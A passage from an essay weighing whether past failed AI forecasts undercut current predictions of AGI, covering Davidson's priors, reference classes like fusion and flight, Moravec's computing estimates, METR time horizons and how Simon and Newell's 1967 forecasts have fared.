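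The size of the adjustment depends on how firmly a person held their first estimate, so a skeptic can argue for a larger adjustment by assuming the estimate was held loosely. Someone who believed in 1956 that AGI would be either very easy or close to impossible should lower their estimate sharply after early failure, because it rules out "very easy". In the most extreme version Davidson considered, 50 years of failure cuts a yearly chance of 1/100 to 1/600, while in his preferred version it cuts it only to 1/150. He found the larger drop unreasonable, since a person who gives a project a 1/100 chance each year should not be surprised when it takes more than 50 years.

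He treated the possibility that AGI is impossible in a similar way. Someone who in 1956 saw a 20 percent chance that AGI was impossible, and a 1/300 chance that it would arrive in the first year if it was possible, should have raised the 20 percent only to 23 percent by 2020. With a first-year chance of 1/10, it should have risen to 67 percent.

The starting year is also open to argument. With a first-year chance of 1/300, counting from 1956 gives AGI a 4.2 percent chance by 2036. Counting from 2000, about when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, gives 4.8 percent. Counting from 1650, when philosophers were trying to represent reasoning in symbols, gives 2.3 percent. Counting from 5000 BC, on the view that people have tried to automate their work since then, gives 0.22 percent. That last figure gives ancient years the same weight as modern ones, although technical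 progress was far slower then. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 counted as 139 to 220 modern years, and the estimate rose to about 3 percent.

The starting year matters much more for people who began as optimists. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of AI by 2036 is 7 percent counting from 1800 and 43 percent counting from 2000.

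Calendar years may be the wrong thing to count, since a handful of people worked on AI in 1960 and many thousands do now. Davidson also counted each 1 percent increase in the total years of work that researchers had put into AI as one attempt. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11 percent a year, while American research overall had grown by 4.3 percent, so each recent year contained more attempts than a year in a typical field. He also tried counting each 1 percent increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI system. The result then depends on future spending, and his assumptions for the cost of the most expensive system by 2036 ranged from $100 million to $100 billion.

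| What counts as an attempt | Low estimate for 2036 | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Combining these, and starting with a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson estimated an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20 percent chance by 2100. He considered anything from 1 to 18 percent plausible for 2036. He also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the 2036 estimate should drop to 4.6 percent.

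That is very far below the forecasts of November 2026, but the two do not contradict each other, because Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about how close researchers are to AGI. He conceded that for some people this is the most important evidence. His number is a prior, which is what the listener in the first example needed. If that listener started from 5 percent instead of 20, hearing informative forecasters say "soon" would raise the estimate to 14 percent. Anyone who gives a much higher number needs strong evidence from present systems.

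A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the report, objected that AGI research has no clear-cut "first trial" whose probability could help estimate that of later ones, and called the method useless. The objection is right about how research works. Researchers build on earlier results, so successive years aren't independent trials the way throws of the dice are.

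But the model can still be useful if years of research are not like rolls of dice. Its first-year chance expresses how long one would have expected the whole project to take, and people can argue about that directly. Davidson also tried models in which researchers had to complete several steps in order. These gave AGI almost no chance in the early decades, but after about 50 years they agreed with the simple model to within a factor of two. The weak point is the first-year chance, which he called highly subjective and had to estimate by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to do.

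### Fusion, flight and atomic energy

Such a comparison requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to AGI to suggest how it will go. Skeptics usually choose fusion power. In August 1955, the month of the Dartmouth proposal, the physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference in Geneva that people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. They had not done so by 1975, and people have made the same joke about fusion as about AI ever since. No power station runs on fusion. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but the lasers had drawn about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the reaction released.

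People who expect AGI soon prefer the example of powered flight. In October 1903, after one of Samuel Langley's aircraft fell into the Potomac, The New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later. Wilbur Wright later admitted telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years.

They also often cite atomic energy. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The first reactor ran nine years later. Rutherford was right that the methods of 1933 used far more energy than they released, but he wrongly assumed that nobody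 would find a better one.

None of these stories proves much alone, because everyone already knew that experts can be too hopeful or too gloomy. Open Philanthropy observes that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on a few examples, with people who think it feasible citing forecasts that came true and people who think it hopeless citing ones that failed.

The stories also bear on different claims. Rutherford's case is a good reply to someone who is sure that AGI is impossible or centuries away, but it has little to do with the track-record argument, because he was not rejecting a long series of failed promises. Flight is a closer parallel to AI, because inventors had promised and failed for decades, and their record looked just as bad in the month before success as it had ten years earlier. Fusion is the closest of the three, with expert forecasts made in the same years as those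 for AI, similar predicted dates and repeated delays.

Even fusion is an imperfect comparison for AI. A large fusion experiment can take decades to build, while an AI researcher can try an idea within days, so a year of AI research may contain many more attempts. Fusion forecasts also depended on money. A 1976 US government plan gave different schedules for different budgets, and under the smallest budget a demonstration reactor would never be built. Spending later fell below even that level. A twenty-year forecast that assumed enough funding has not really failed if the funding was never provided.

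It is better to use several reference classes and say how much weight each deserves than to trade anecdotes. Davidson used four, and thought the most relevant was technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and drew from them a cautious first-year chance of success of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. He admitted that a list of successes is biased, much as a list of failures is.

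Inventions that transformed work and society are rarer. Davidson counted two in all of history and concluded that the first-year chance should be below 1/130. He also noted that if scientists are now trying to build ten such technologies, and we expect fewer than 0.5 successes per decade, each technology should have less than a 1/100 chance of success per year.

Davidson's best data came from mathematics, where AI Impacts had found that a notable unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any year. He considered this the least relevant reference class, since building AGI is not much like proving a theorem, but it shows that a long run of failure can end with little warning. Armstrong and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, as their example of a problem that needs new insight and whose solution nobody can schedule. It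 still had no proof after more than 160 years, so Laplace's rule gave it less than a 1 percent chance of being settled in the next year, but it was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI.

Mathematics may also provide a test of Laplace's rule. In *Measure is unceasing* (2023), Nuño Sempere collected 206 open conjectures and calculated that, if the rule works, 6 to 16 should be settled within three years and 23 to 40 within ten. He planned to trust the rule less if the totals fell well outside these ranges. AI has since settled some of the most famous open problems, so the ten-year total may be better evidence of what happens when the chance of success, which the rule assumes is constant, suddenly changes.

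### Whether old and new forecasts belong in one class

The track-record argument needs its own reference class of forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues note that people who group cases together to predict a new one rarely justify the grouping beyond a general resemblance. The forecasts here are all about AGI but otherwise differ a good deal. Simon and Newell reasoned from a few programs that worked, Hans Moravec compared the computing power of machines with that of the brain, and the AI Futures Project extends measured trends in what AI systems can do.

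These differences ought to matter, because some methods are better than others. Muehlhauser cites a large review of past technology forecasts, which suggested that extending measured trends usually works better than relying on experts' judgment. If so, the failure of Simon's judgment is only weak evidence against a forecast based on trends.

The skeptic's best reply is that the forecasters share incentives and habits that matter more than their methods. Predicting an early date brings money and attention, optimists are more likely to become forecasters, and mistakes take decades to show. Forecasters also lack feedback, since AGI has not yet arrived. Armstrong and colleagues draw on research showing that experts judge well when they repeat the same task and quickly learn the result, and badly when the task is unique and the result comes late or never.

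The methods may also have more in common than they seem to. A forecaster who extrapolates a trend in computing power or test scores still has to decide which point on it corresponds to AGI, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that this decision rests on expert judgment. The pioneers who thought that whoever understood chess would understand the human intellect made their mistake at this step.

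Muehlhauser similarly found in conversation that when he changed people's minds about one part of their reasoning, such as how much past failures should count, their overall estimate rarely moved. He suspected that their estimates had never come from the reasons they gave, and allowed that this might be true of his own forecasts. He also thought that Moravec's and Kurzweil's calculations might have influenced many of the experts whose opinions seemed to confirm them.

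This reply keeps old failures relevant, but it also weakens the skeptic's case. If shared habits make all the forecasters one class, their failures are not independent. Simon, Minsky and the rest of their circle made much the same mistake about symbolic AI in the same fifteen years, and a dozen forecasts that failed for one reason should count as little more than one. In the earlier example, a single failure cuts the chance that forecasters are informative from 50 percent to 25, and a new forecast of "soon" would still raise the chance of AGI from 20 percent to 23.

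Forecasters can also distinguish themselves from the class. Armstrong and colleagues recommend judging them on their smaller predictions, which come due in months or a few years. If the field consistently promised too much, those predictions should be too optimistic as well, but over the past 18 months most of them have underestimated progress. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that today's forecasters simply repeat the optimism of the 1960s. It does not vindicate anyone's date for AGI, because a person can be right about next year's test scores and still misjudge how far those scores are from AGI.

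## Whether today's systems differ from those of the 1960s in ways that matter

If the forecasts of the 1960s failed for a reason that has since disappeared, their failure is weak evidence against forecasts made now. People who expect AGI soon usually offer at least one such reason. Early researchers had very little computing power. Most of them wrote rules by hand, while researchers now train neural networks on data. Their programs also worked only in small artificial settings, while today's systems do many kinds of real work. Some people also point to the revenues of AI companies or to scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's errors to the computation and data used to train it.

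These differences are all real, but a skeptic can accept them and still doubt that they explain the old failures, or suspect that something else is missing.

### Too little computing power

Hans Moravec, then a graduate student working on computer vision at Stanford, argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) that the machines in AI laboratories were "a hundred thousand to a million times too slow" to match the human nervous system at what it does best. After twenty years of research, programs could play good amateur chess and do calculus. But they could understand spoken commands only from a vocabulary of about a hundred words, and a typical visual task was deciding whether there was a screw on the end of a shaft.

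He reached his figure by comparing human vision with the PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI research. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, so he treated the eye as a camera that sends ten images a second, each with a million points. He estimated that the visual part of the brain is thick enough to apply a thousand simple operations, such as finding edges, to each image. That makes 10,000 whole-image operations a second. A carefully written program on the PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for each operation, so the computer was 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, times too slow. He reduced this to about 100,000 because a computer can skip operations it does not need.

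Moravec thought his colleagues had once worried about the problem and then stopped mentioning it, partly because admitting it could make AI look impractical and cost them funding. If he was right, the need for money encouraged early optimism in a less obvious way than Bender describes, by giving researchers a reason to keep quiet about one of the best arguments against their own forecasts.

According to Moravec (1998), in *The big freeze*, the computing power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, or one million instructions per second, from 1960 to 1990. Computers kept getting cheaper, but AI laboratories had less money and spread it over more machines. Moravec rated 1 MIPS below the power of an insect's nervous system. If computing power was what mattered, thirty of the seventy years of failure count as little more than one attempt, because researchers kept trying with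 the same inadequate computing power.

A 1-MIPS computer running all year executes about 3 × 10¹³ instructions. OpenAI reported using about 3 × 10²³ operations to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020, which would have taken the older machine ten billion years. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than a thousand times as many as GPT-3. The IBM 701's 73,728 bits of memory would hold three or four pages of typing. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and at 16 bits each they would fill the memory of about 38 million IBM 701s.

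Moravec's own forecasts are a reason to doubt that computing power was the only thing missing. In 1978 he thought that engineers could close the gap in ten years and that machines might equal people by the next decade. Twenty years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he calculated that a robot vision program needs about 1,000 MIPS to do the work of the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS. He expected computers that fast to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

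That estimate depends heavily on how one scales up from the retina. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec explains that he first scaled by the number of neurons, then switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. With the figures in his 1998 paper, scaling by neuron count would give an estimate a hundred times lower.

Around 2005, the fastest supercomputers passed 100 million MIPS, Moravec's estimate for the brain, and AGI did not follow. Moravec had allowed for this, because he thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. GPT-3 is harder to reconcile with his estimate. Its training took 3 × 10²³ operations, which a brain would need about a century to perform at his rate, yet the model fell well short of AGI. Either his estimate was far too low, or the training lacked something that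 brains have.

Better ideas can also replace computing power. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second to beat the world champion. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament at grandmaster level while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second.

Moravec compared AI to flight, which he thought was heartbreakingly difficult without enough engine power and easy with it. The history of flight doesn't support him very well. The aircraft that Samuel Langley lost in the Potomac in 1903 had a 52-horsepower engine. The one that the Wright brothers flew that December had only about 12 horsepower, but they had worked out how to control an aircraft in the air. Moravec also blamed the failures of AI on its methods, not just its hardware. He thought that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made a giant mistake by copying only the conscious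 surface of human thought, when most human skill is unconscious.

### Rules written by hand and rules learned from data

Early researchers wrote rules partly because their computers were so weak. Moravec observed that at 1 million instructions per second (MIPS) the best programs are efficient and hand-crafted, but that at 100 MIPS a program can evaluate so many possibilities that programmers cannot set all its parameters themselves, and learning works better. In the late 1980s, programs that read printed text used hand-built detectors for the parts of each letter. By the late 1990s, the best ones learned everything from examples. Speech recognition changed in the same way. Sphinx II, which Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers.

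Translation was symbolic AI's most public failure. The 1966 ALPAC report found that "there has been no machine translation of general scientific text" and that none was in immediate prospect. The government then cancelled its funding for the work, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had explained the difficulty in 1960 with the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A reader knows that this pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. A rule-based program would need dictionary entries for both meanings, a rule that containers are larger than their contents, and the sizes of boxes, pens and everything else that people mention. Bar-Hillel pointed out that this amounted to giving the machine a universal encyclopedia, which he dismissed as chimerical. He concluded that no imaginable program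 could choose the right meaning.

An LLM learns from text rather than from an encyclopedia written for it. Training starts with random parameters and, after each prediction of the next word, adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next word more probable. After trillions of words, the network predicts well partly because it has learned regularities in the things people write about, including which objects fit inside which others. Bar-Hillel was right that translation requires such knowledge, but wrong that a program couldn't learn it. LLMs now routinely translate sentences like his.

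Skeptics reply that machine learning already seemed new and exciting in 1958. In July of that year, the US Navy demonstrated Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, simulated on an IBM computer. After about fifty trials, it could distinguish cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The Navy hoped for a conscious machine, but this result gave very little support for that hope. A simple perceptron gives each input a weight, adds up the weights of the inputs that are on, and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. When the answer is wrong, the learning rule slightly raises or lowers the weights of the inputs that were on.

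Such a unit cannot learn even to output "yes" only when exactly one of two inputs is on, however much training or computing power it gets. Each weight must exceed the threshold for the unit to output "yes" when either input is on alone. The threshold must be at least zero for it to output "no" when neither is on, because the total is then zero. But when both inputs are on, the total is more than twice the threshold, so the unit outputs "yes" when it should output "no".

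Minsky and Seymour Papert proved more general limits of this kind in a 1969 book. According to the textbook Muehlhauser quotes, funding for neural networks then dwindled to almost nothing. A network with an extra layer between input and output can solve the two-input problem, but researchers lacked a practical way to train one. In the 1980s they widely adopted backpropagation, which works backward from an error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Developers still use it to train LLMs.

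Some early AI systems learned too, including Rosenblatt's perceptron and Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which was one of the few real successes at the time of the Dartmouth meeting, so learning alone doesn't set today's systems apart. The perceptron differed in kind from a program of hand-written rules, and the hopes Rosenblatt raised still failed. Those who argue that the change in method matters need the narrower claim that learning now works on problems that neither hand-written rules nor earlier networks could solve. Translation is good evidence for that claim, but it doesn't show whether the same method will be enough for everything else.

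### A wider range of tasks

The programs of the 1960s seemed more capable than they were because their makers chose the problems. In a history that Muehlhauser quotes, Daniel Crevier concludes that the programs' techniques were useful only for "carefully simplified problems in restricted areas". The computer designer Danny Hillis visited MIT's AI laboratory as a freshman in 1974 and found it growing explosively. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the simple demonstrations had, he recalled, "turned out to be just that", and the methods were not working on larger problems.

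An LLM can attempt almost any task that someone can describe in words, so researchers can test it on work they did not design it for. METR's time horizon, probably the best-known measure of progress on such work, expresses the difficulty of a task as the time it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times. Agents fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

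P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, and *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which the formula gives 50 percent.

The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR needed the new tasks because its old ones could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

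A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times come to each task without background knowledge, as a new employee would, so someone who knew the project might need much less time. Tasks near the horizon also don't all have a 50% chance of success. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

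In January, one of the measure's main authors warned in METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision. Two later analyses suggest by how much. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same applies to the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. He could not test whether METR had hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

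Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Advancing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than advancing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier progress look less impressive, but it does not undermine the rise since March 2025, which started from tasks of about an hour, above the 2-to-30-minute range.

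### What the tests leave out

Chess once seemed to test the core of human intellect, but computers mastered it without gaining broader intelligence. METR's tasks could have a similar weakness. They come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can usually check the answers. METR expects time horizons to vary greatly between fields, and its researchers found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

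Checkable answers matter because developers use them in training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a correct answer, so the method works best where a computer can tell which answers are correct. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. AI has also found impressive proofs of famous conjectures, but proofs are another kind of answer that a computer can check.

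METR's November tests also included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good test is ordinary work for a METR researcher, so failing at it is significant for systems that people expect to replace AI researchers within about a year.

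Reliability is easier to measure now that companies publish results from their own work. OpenAI examined how coding agents were speeding up its research in *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents finished 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argued from OpenAI's data and similar data from Google that extrapolations from METR's tests greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He estimated from METR's trend that the best models of September should complete 26.7-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. That task length is 133 times the figure for OpenAI's own work and 177 times the figure for Google's. The last two rows of this table show the times implied by his ratios.

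| Type of work | Success rate | Time a person needs |
|---|---|---|
| METR's checkable tasks, best public models | 50% | Up to 27 hours |
| Delegated research at OpenAI | 46% | 2 to 4 hours |
| Delegated work at OpenAI | 80% | About 12 minutes |
| Delegated work at Google | 80% | About 9 minutes |

The ratio of 133 compares the best models anywhere with whatever OpenAI was using. When Naam matched the models, the ratio for OpenAI fell to 33. In an addendum, he also takes up the objection that some delegated tasks may be impossible. Researchers often try ideas that don't work, and if one task in five were impossible, no agent could succeed more than 80 percent of the time, however short the tasks were.

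The first two rows avoid most of these problems, but they differ by about a factor of ten. If horizons on real research doubled every 3.6 months, as they do on METR's tasks, they would lag by only about a year. But Naam found that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the gap will widen, and forecasts based on METR's trend will give dates that are too early.

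METR's tests don't include physical work. Physical work matters less for AGI, which concerns intellectual work, than for Simon's prediction that machines would do "any work that a man can do". Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, years after 2020, the date by which several companies had promised self-driving cars. But these taxis do only one job. Robots, some of which now run on language models, are only beginning to show the breadth that distinguishes LLMs from early programs.

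Still, hard tasks that tests leave out can become easier for computers. In 1978 Moravec listed seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning as the areas where computers had been most disappointing. Phones now transcribe speech and recognize faces, and LLMs answer many questions that once seemed to require common sense.

### Effort or insight

Much of the disagreement is about what kind of work remains. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which is progress through hard work and money, from insight, which depends on unexpected new ideas. People predict grind fairly well. Even video games, which take a lot of creative work, usually come out reasonably close to the announced date. Insight is much harder to predict, especially in AI compared with mathematics. Mathematicians working on the Riemann hypothesis know exactly what they have to prove, but nobody can list the insights that AGI requires.

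A forecast based on grind, meaning steady work without new ideas, is therefore only as good as the argument that such work is enough. Armstrong and Sotala complained that many forecasters predicted when computers would match the brain without showing that AGI would need no new ideas. They found this argument convincing for only a few approaches, including scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer. LLM developers cannot point to a working original in the same way, because an LLM is not a copy of a brain.

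Forecasters who extend METR's time-horizon trend are treating AGI as mostly a matter of steady work. LeCun believes that machines still need a different way of learning about the world, which would require a new insight. If he is right, time horizons could keep rising on software tasks without leading to AGI.

A steady trend can contain many insights, though. Computer chips are Armstrong and Sotala's best example of grind, but Moravec describes how often chip progress seemed about to end. In the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip were about 3 micrometers across, experienced engineers published many articles warning of the limits ahead. The industry then switched to light of shorter wavelengths, better insulators and a more precise way of adding impurities to silicon. Many of these solutions had existed in laboratories for years. Progress sped up, and similar articles appeared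 in 1996. No one could have scheduled the individual inventions, but thousands of well-funded engineers produced them at a fairly regular rate.

AI might be progressing in the same way. Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. They thought the trend in chips needed little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe. The trend in time horizons looks more fragile. It probably would have been slower if researchers had not learned, around 2024, to use reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before answering. Extending the trend for several years assumes that more discoveries of that size will come soon enough. That's a reasonable assumption for small and medium-sized insights, since the field has so many researchers and so much money. A missing idea as important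 as backpropagation, which took more than a decade after 1969 to come into wide use, could delay AGI much longer.

### "This time is different"

Skeptics also have a general objection to all these claimed differences. LeCun points out that every generation of AI researchers thought it had what its predecessors lacked. Each could give reasons. Simon had the first working programs, Rosenblatt had a machine that learned, and the builders of expert systems had knowledge from real experts. If such reasons were worthless before, people should be suspicious of new ones.

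The objection is a good reason to demand more evidence, but it cannot settle whether today's systems differ in ways that matter. If AGI is possible, some generation will be right to say that its case is different, and skeptics could raise the same objection then. They need a way to judge whether such a claim is justified before the outcome is known.

One useful test of a supposed difference is whether the earlier systems lacked it. Learning fails this test because the perceptron learned. Revenue is also a weak candidate. By 1986 an expert system that configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company about $40 million a year, according to the textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, yet expert systems did not lead to AGI. The amounts are far larger now, but they mainly show that AI is useful. Computing power passes the test easily, because the earlier systems had far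 less of it.

A claimed difference is also more convincing if someone identified the obstacle before it was overcome, because people who explain a failure afterwards can always find something that has changed. Moravec identified the shortage of computing power in the 1970s, when his colleagues did not welcome the news, and estimated its size. Bar-Hillel identified the lack of knowledge of the world in 1960. Computers have since largely overcome both obstacles, and the abilities that Moravec and Bar-Hillel said depended on them, vision and translation, have improved. This is much better evidence than Simon had in 1957, when he extrapolated from a handful of programs to the whole range of human thought.

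But both men identified obstacles to particular abilities, and a forecast of AGI requires that no serious obstacle remains. Nobody can prove that directly, but a forecaster can predict what should happen within a year or two if nothing important is missing, using tasks that developers have not trained their models to do. Delegated research inside AI companies is a good candidate, because it is messy and the companies badly want it to succeed. If agents go from finishing half of the three-hour research tasks to half of the thirty-hour ones about as quickly as they did on METR's tests, it will be hard to argue that the tests leave out what is difficult. If agents can still finish only half of the research tasks that take a few hours when METR's figure reaches several weeks, skeptics will have good reason to compare METR's tasks to chess.

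## When an old forecast counts as fulfilled

Anyone who says that AGI is "still" twenty years away is claiming both that the old dates were wrong and that the machines Simon and Minsky predicted still do not exist. The second claim depends on what would count as such a machine. A computer that can beat the world chess champion has existed since 1997, but a machine that can do any work a person can do does not yet exist.

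A forecast that misses its deadline may be fulfilled late or never. "Never" is provisional, since something that has not happened in seventy years may still happen next year. A forecast that comes true late was still false by its deadline, which shows that the forecaster misjudged how long the work would take but was right about what machines could eventually do.

### Simon and Newell's forecasts for 1967

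All four of the ten-year forecasts were false by their deadline. The date on which each came true, if it has, depends on how strictly one reads it:

| What Simon and Newell expected by 1967 | Came true, on a generous reading | Came true, on a strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| A computer as world chess champion | 1997 | 1997 |
| An important new theorem, discovered and proved by a computer | 1976 | 2026 |
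| Computer music that critics value highly | About 1997 | Still open |
| Most psychological theories as programs, or as statements about programs | 1970s, for thinking and memory only | Not yet |

The chess forecast is the easiest to score. In 1967 the best program, MIT's Mac Hack, played like a modest amateur, though it beat Hubert Dreyfus. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match in New York, after losing to him 4–2 the year before. The title was not at stake, and the chess authorities do not let computers compete for it. But Simon and Newell's forecast made an exception for rules that bar computers from competing, so playing strength is the only fair test.

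Deep Blue won mostly by searching enormous numbers of positions, not by the heuristics they had in mind. The forecast came true thirty years late, and the win gave little support to the theory behind it.

The theorem forecast is harder to score because "discover and prove" covers several kinds of work. Simon and Newell's own program had found proofs only for theorems that mathematicians already knew. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring countries match, a problem dating from 1852. They reduced it to nearly 2,000 cases and used a computer to check them. The result was new and important, but Appel and Haken devised the proof, and the computer did the checking that was too long to do by hand.

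In 1996 a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory searched for about eight days and found a proof of the Robbins conjecture, a question about the axioms of logic that had been open since the 1930s. McCune had not known how the proof would go, so the computer did discover it, but few mathematicians outside the specialty would call the theorem important.

Meanwhile, mathematicians were learning to check proofs by computer. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a person write out an argument precisely enough for a computer to verify every step. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, who was not entirely sure of one of his own proofs, publicly backed an effort to check it in Lean. Johan Commelin, who worked on the project, told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he worried about spending two years on it only to hear that everyone already knew the theorem was true. The computer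 confirmed a proof that Scholze had already written.

Language models began to find proofs themselves, and Lean made it possible to trust proofs that nobody had read. According to Lean's project history, by April 2026 OpenAI had used one of its models to discover a new result about Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before certain patterns are unavoidable. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the results that followed. In May OpenAI announced that an LLM had, for the first time, settled a somewhat famous problem, a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. In October it released 706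 significant results at once.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs and by the next day had confirmed that every step was valid. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

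A strict reader could object that people posed all these problems and did some of the work. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster were making progress on the same problem as OpenAI, using a research program that two other mathematicians had started. But *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing of the Riemann hypothesis that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Mathematicians usually credit a theorem to whoever proves it, even if someone else conjectured it. By that standard, the forecast came true in 2026, 59 years after its deadline.

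Forecasts about music are even harder to judge. The usual evidence is a blind listening test. In the best-known one, held at the University of Oregon in 1997, a pianist played three pieces in the style of Bach: one by Bach, one by the music theorist Steve Larson, and one by Experiments in Musical Intelligence, a program that the composer David Cope had written to recombine patterns from a given composer's works. The audience decided that the program's piece was the real Bach and that Larson's was by the computer.

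Newer programs generate whole songs, including the vocals. In 2025 the streaming service Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos played two AI songs and one human song to 9,000 people in eight countries and reported that 97 percent could not tell which was which. This result is less decisive than it sounds, because if listeners had to judge all three songs correctly, seven out of eight would have failed by guessing at random. Flavio Figueiredo and colleagues ran a more careful test the same year, asking people to pick the AI song from a pair. Their listeners did little better than chance when the two songs were unrelated, but were right about two-thirds of the time when the songs were similar.

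These tests measure whether people can identify the composer. Simon and Newell predicted that critics would find "considerable aesthetic value" in the music, but a song can pass for human without having much, since many human songs have little. Cope's program came closer because it imitated great composers, though some of the value in its music came from Bach. In 2023, Daniel Shank and colleagues found that participants liked classical excerpts less when told that an AI had composed them. If critics react the same way, their acceptance depends partly on what they know about the composer. The forecast has probably come true late, but critics have reached no consensus that would settle it.

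The forecast about psychology has done worst. Simon and Newell helped change how psychologists study thinking. They compared the steps of their programs with transcripts of people solving problems aloud, and others later built programs that simulate memory, attention and learning together. Under the second half of the forecast, which covers "qualitative statements" about the characteristics of programs, a theory can also count if nobody has programmed it. In 1968, a year after the deadline, Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin published an influential theory of memory in which they compared its fixed parts to a computer's hardware and a person's strategies for remembering to programs.

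But Simon and Newell's forecast was about most theories in psychology. Research on personality, relationships and mental illness still relies mainly on theories stated in ordinary language, such as Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance. In 2021, Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin were still urging psychologists to use computational models to develop their theories. The forecast has therefore come true for only part of psychology.

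### "Any work" and "few compartments"

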